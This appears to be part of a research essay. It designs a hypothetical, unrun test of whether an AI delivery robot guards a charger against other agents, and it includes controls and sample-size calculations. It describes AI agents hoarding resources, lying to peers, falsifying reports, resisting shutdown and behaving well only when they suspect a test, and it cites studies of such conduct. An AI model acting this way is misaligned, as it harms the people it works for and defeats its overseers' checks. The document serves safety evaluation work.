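None of the experiments so far has both removed the likely sources of a behaviour from training and placed the agent among others that could respond to it. The three delivery robots are a convenient setting for a test that does both. Nobody has run this test, and its times and parcel counts are invented.

### Naming the goal and giving it a price

Before any run, the testers write down the unassigned goal they are looking for and the action that would reveal it. Here the goal is to keep other robots off the charger. Robot A would reveal it by staying on the contacts for at least ten minutes after its battery is full, with parcels still to deliver. Until the battery is full, A may just be charging. The testers can score this from a log of positions, times and battery levels, without guessing what A intended. If they chose the action after reading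 the transcripts, they could pick whatever looked most purposeful, as Washoe's trainers did with "water bird".

Staying must also make A do worse at its assigned task, because otherwise a robot with two goals can look exactly like a robot with one. In the simulated building every delivery takes ten minutes, so A delivers one parcel fewer for each ten minutes it stays. Arike, Donoway and colleagues built a similar conflict into a trading simulation in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025). Each share suited either high profits or low emissions but not both, so an agent had to give up some of one goal to pursue the other.

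The testers then run two versions in which staying loses A one parcel but brings different benefits. In the long-battery version, a full battery lasts the whole shift, so A gains nothing by staying. In the short-battery version, it lasts half the shift. Robot B arrives just as A finishes charging. If A leaves, B takes the charger for the rest of the shift, and A later runs flat and loses three parcels. If A stays, B gives up after ten minutes and doesn't return, so A loses one parcel instead of three. A can work this out from a log of earlier shifts. A robot that reasons its way to guarding should therefore stay only in the short-battery version, while one that guards out of habit, or for its own sake, should stay in both.

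Published results disagree about how much the usefulness of misconduct affects how often models engage in it. Hopman and colleagues got Gemini 3 Pro to falsify a budget summary in 59% of runs by adding a passage that encouraged agency. The rate fell to 7% when the model's summary was only one input among many. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues tested 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces and found that whether misconduct would achieve its purpose made little difference to how often it happened. But they had described whether it would work less prominently than other features, such as threats to the model, and they did not know whether the models had understood it.

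To check for this in the charger test, the testers can give separate copies of the model the same instructions and log, and ask how many parcels A would lose by staying and by leaving. If the copies get the arithmetic wrong, the testers can learn little about A's goals by comparing the two versions.

### Blocking the first route

In some runs, the charger pushes off any robot with a full battery. A robot that was on the charger only because of a software fault should then stand still or go back to its deliveries. A robot with the goal of keeping B away might park in the doorway, tell B that the charger is broken, or run its own battery down so that the charger lets it back on. The testers list such ways of keeping B away beforehand, and readers who don't know which condition a run came from look for others.

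If guarding is rare, few runs will reach this point. The testers can save each run when A starts guarding and restart it several times from there, with and without the block, much as Fish and colleagues rewound their pricing runs. Restarts from one saved run share a history, so they don't count as independent runs.

### Changing the company

A works alone in some runs, beside scripted robots in others, and beside live copies of its own model in the rest. When A is alone, no other robot competes for the charger, so these runs measure how often A lingers there for other reasons. The scripted robots follow a timetable and never react. If A lingers more often beside them than alone, the presence of others matters. If it lingers even more often beside live copies, their reactions may matter too.

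But live robots might visit the charger more often than scripted ones. To check, the testers replay the movements of B and C from a live run beside a fresh copy of A, so that B and C arrive at the same times but cannot respond to A.

A's instructions must be word-for-word the same in every condition, including a line about other robots that may use the charger. In Vaid's experiments, the closest published model for this part of the design, one extra sentence was enough to start the cheating. The amount of text A reads should also match across conditions, because live robots add to it. In experiments by Järviniemi and colleagues, irrelevant extra material made Anthropic's models misbehave more often and Meta's less often.

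### Changing the words, the peer and the training

The testers write several neutral versions of the prompt, plus one that says "whatever it takes" and one with a rule that fully charged robots must leave the charger. They put the rule sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message, because an instruction's position affected obedience in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. They keep A's tools the same throughout, because removing one file-editing tool cut the rate of falsification from 59% to 7% in the budget test by Hopman and colleagues.

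Next, they replace robot B with a human porter who needs to charge an electric trolley, and then with an unattended battery pack on a conveyor belt. If A keeps all three off the charger equally often, its behavior isn't specific to other robots. They also replace the charger with an ordinary parking bay. If A stays there just as long, it isn't guarding a power supply.

Summerfield and colleagues suggest a similar control for shutdown tests, which often give a model two conflicting instructions. A tester could put the same conflict in a harmless story by telling the model to recommend one dessert and giving it information that another is better. If the model wavers just as much over desserts, its wavering over shutdown is poor evidence of self-preservation.

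All these conditions should run during the same period and in random order. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models* ran the customer-database condition separately and took the results for the peer's weights from another experiment in the study. A company can update a model between two such experiments, and any resulting change in behavior would look like an effect of the file.

To repeat the test at different stages of training, testers need an open model such as Olmo 3, which its developer, Ai2, has released with its training text. They run the test on each saved copy that can use tools, and record how well it delivers parcels and whether it can find the charger. The saved copies show only when guarding appears, so the testers also retrain the model without each suspected source of it.

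These results would support or count against each possible origin:

| Possible origin | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Guarding appears after training in buildings with scarce chargers, but not in a copy that skipped those buildings | Equally skilled earlier copies already guard |
| Other training | Guarding appears after training on something else, such as booking rooms, but not if developers leave that out | Leaving it out changes nothing |
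| Imitation | The earliest capable copy guards, but a model that never read about self-protecting machines does so less | The model without those texts guards just as often |
| Prompt | Guarding depends on a particular phrase | All wordings give similar rates |
| Reasoning during the run | A guards only when it helps, finds another route, and still does both after retraining without the suspected sources | A guards equally with either battery |

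Real results would probably fit more than one row. A phrase in the prompt might matter only because it leads A to reason about its battery. A trained habit could also stop when guarding is useless, so the last row requires both retraining and the right response to the battery.

If the goal belonged to the group instead, each robot would leave the charger promptly when its partners were scripted, but an outside robot would rarely find the charger free when all three were live. If the outsider still couldn't get in after the testers blocked the group's usual method of keeping it out, that would be evidence of a shared goal rather than habits that happen to fit together.

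### Getting guarding to appear

The first version of the building may produce no guarding. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no misconduct in their first versions either, so they modified the scenarios until some appeared. Modifying a scenario this way can create a false result. Suppose the testers adjust the short-battery building until A guards in a few runs, then switch to the long battery and see less guarding. Some of the early cases were luck, so the rate would probably have fallen even if the battery made no difference.

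To reduce this risk, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their changes on randomly chosen combinations of conditions and models. The charger testers could do the same, then finalize the design, record their predictions and start again with new runs.

Researchers should also check their scoring. The program that flagged cheating in Vaid's first experiment was right only 78% of the time. After Vaid revised it, it was right at least 99% of the time in the next six experiments. To check the program, language models that were not told which experimental condition a submission came from read every flagged submission and a random tenth of the others.

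### How many runs

Suppose A stays in 2% of runs alone and in 10% beside other robots. A standard formula gives the number of runs needed in each condition to detect the difference:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). The result is 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.09) / 0.0064, or about 135 independent runs per condition.

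This estimate is slightly too low, because A would stay in only about three of the 135 runs in which it is alone, and the formula is less accurate with such small counts. A common correction raises the number to about 160. With 50 runs per condition, as in *Peer preservation in LLMs*, the testers would detect this difference only about 40% of the time.

Extra comparisons also raise the number of runs needed, because each one adds another chance of a false alarm. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes Holm's correction for this problem. With five planned comparisons, the correction lowers the significance threshold for the clearest result from 5% to 1%, and the formula then gives about 200 runs per condition.

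Testers can save runs by randomly varying several features at once. Two batteries, three wordings and three kinds of peer make 18 combinations, which would take 2,430 runs at 135 runs each. If every run instead gets a random value of each feature, 405 runs provide about 135 for each wording and each kind of peer, and about 200 for each battery. Järviniemi and colleagues varied their 12 features this way. The method works well for estimating the average effect of each feature, but it takes many more runs to find out whether one feature's effect depends on another, such as whether a wording matters only with the short battery.

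They also recommend comparing odds instead of percentage points. Rises from 2% to 10% and from 50% to 58% are both eight points, but the first multiplies the odds of guarding by more than five and the second by about 1.4.

If 300 independent runs show no guarding, the true rate could still be about 1%, because the chance of seeing no case at that rate is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At a 1% rate, a firm with 1,000 robot shifts a day could expect about ten cases a day.

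All these calculations assume independent observations, which robots in one building are not. The usual correction divides the number of robots by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of robots in each building and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their behaviour. In a larger building with 20 robots and a correlation of 0.2, this is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 20 robots provide about as much information as four independent ones. To match 135 independent observations, the testers need 648 robots, or 33 buildings per condition. Someone who ignored the correlation would stop at seven.

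Larger buildings would hardly help, since even 100 robots in one building would count as fewer than five independent ones. The 0.2 is only an assumption, so testers would have to estimate the real figure from a pilot. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) quantified the problem of repeated samples in tests of language models, and *evalci* provides a correction for it. Vaid's largest experiment, for example, had 2,292 live agents in each round but only 12 networks, too few to establish whether cheating spread further in random networks (34%) than in clustered ones (26%).

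Pairing also makes small samples more informative. Arike and colleagues matched each of 20 test runs with a baseline run that had the same random starting conditions, and subtracted one result from the other. They scored what the agents bought and, in some settings, what the agents failed to sell. But before averaging, they counted negative differences, meaning those in the favourable direction, as zero. Random variation alone would then produce some apparent drift, so the charger testers should keep the negative differences.

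### Goals the test would miss

More runs won't reveal A's goal if A suspects a test each time and hides it. The parcel firm could plant the opportunity in its own scheduling software, much as *AutoHoney* uses production code. A clean result would then be more reassuring, but it could not rule out a model that behaves well whenever it is unsure whether it is being tested.

A single shift also can't reveal a goal that takes months to achieve. A robot might write reports that gradually persuade the firm to give it priority at the charger, and no ten-minute measure would detect this. The test would also miss a goal that the testers had not thought to name.

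With a closed commercial model, testers can still change the prompt, the battery and which other agents are present. They could find that guarding depends on a phrase in the prompt or on the presence of rivals. If it depends on neither, they couldn't tell whether it came from reward or imitation, because they can't see the training data or retrain the model without part of it.

Even a complete set of results would support a claim about only one model in one kind of building. Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that their much larger study provided no direct evidence for or against instrumental convergence, because they had no explicit account of what the models believed or which outcomes they were acting towards. The charger test avoids some of this difficulty because its gains and losses can be counted, but this is possible only because the building is so simple.

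### Proposed standards

Reid and colleagues conclude that testers still lack adequate methods and standards for multi-agent systems. They recommend assembling the whole system in a controlled environment, starting with few agents and limited actions, and running it repeatedly. They also suggest deliberately introducing faults, such as delayed replies or a missing agent. They want to find out whether a system is safe to use, so their test should be as close to real use as possible. The charger test is less realistic because it uses scripted robots to separate causes that occur together in a real building, so a firm would need both kinds of test.

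*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes that reports should at minimum cover the exact model, the software around it, the state of the environment, repeated trials and a record of every action. It also separates what an agent attempted from what it completed, which would be useful here because a robot that tries to block the doorway and fails has still looked for another route.

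The same standard requires a lone agent to have the same total budget for computation and tools as the team. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) examined 123 comparisons in which a team was more accurate than a single quick answer from one model, and 53 of them no longer favoured the team when the lone model could draw several answers. The rule suits claims about what a group achieves, but for claims about A's own behaviour, A should have the same budget in every condition. Otherwise, a lone robot with three robots' worth of computation would have more time to think of reasons to stay.

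*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) adds a check that the log attributes each action to the right agent. This check is easy to overlook when three copies of one model write to the same files, and in July 2026 one of the OpenAI agents accidentally impersonated another. If the log attributes agent B's message to agent A, the testers could look in A's training for a goal that A never had.
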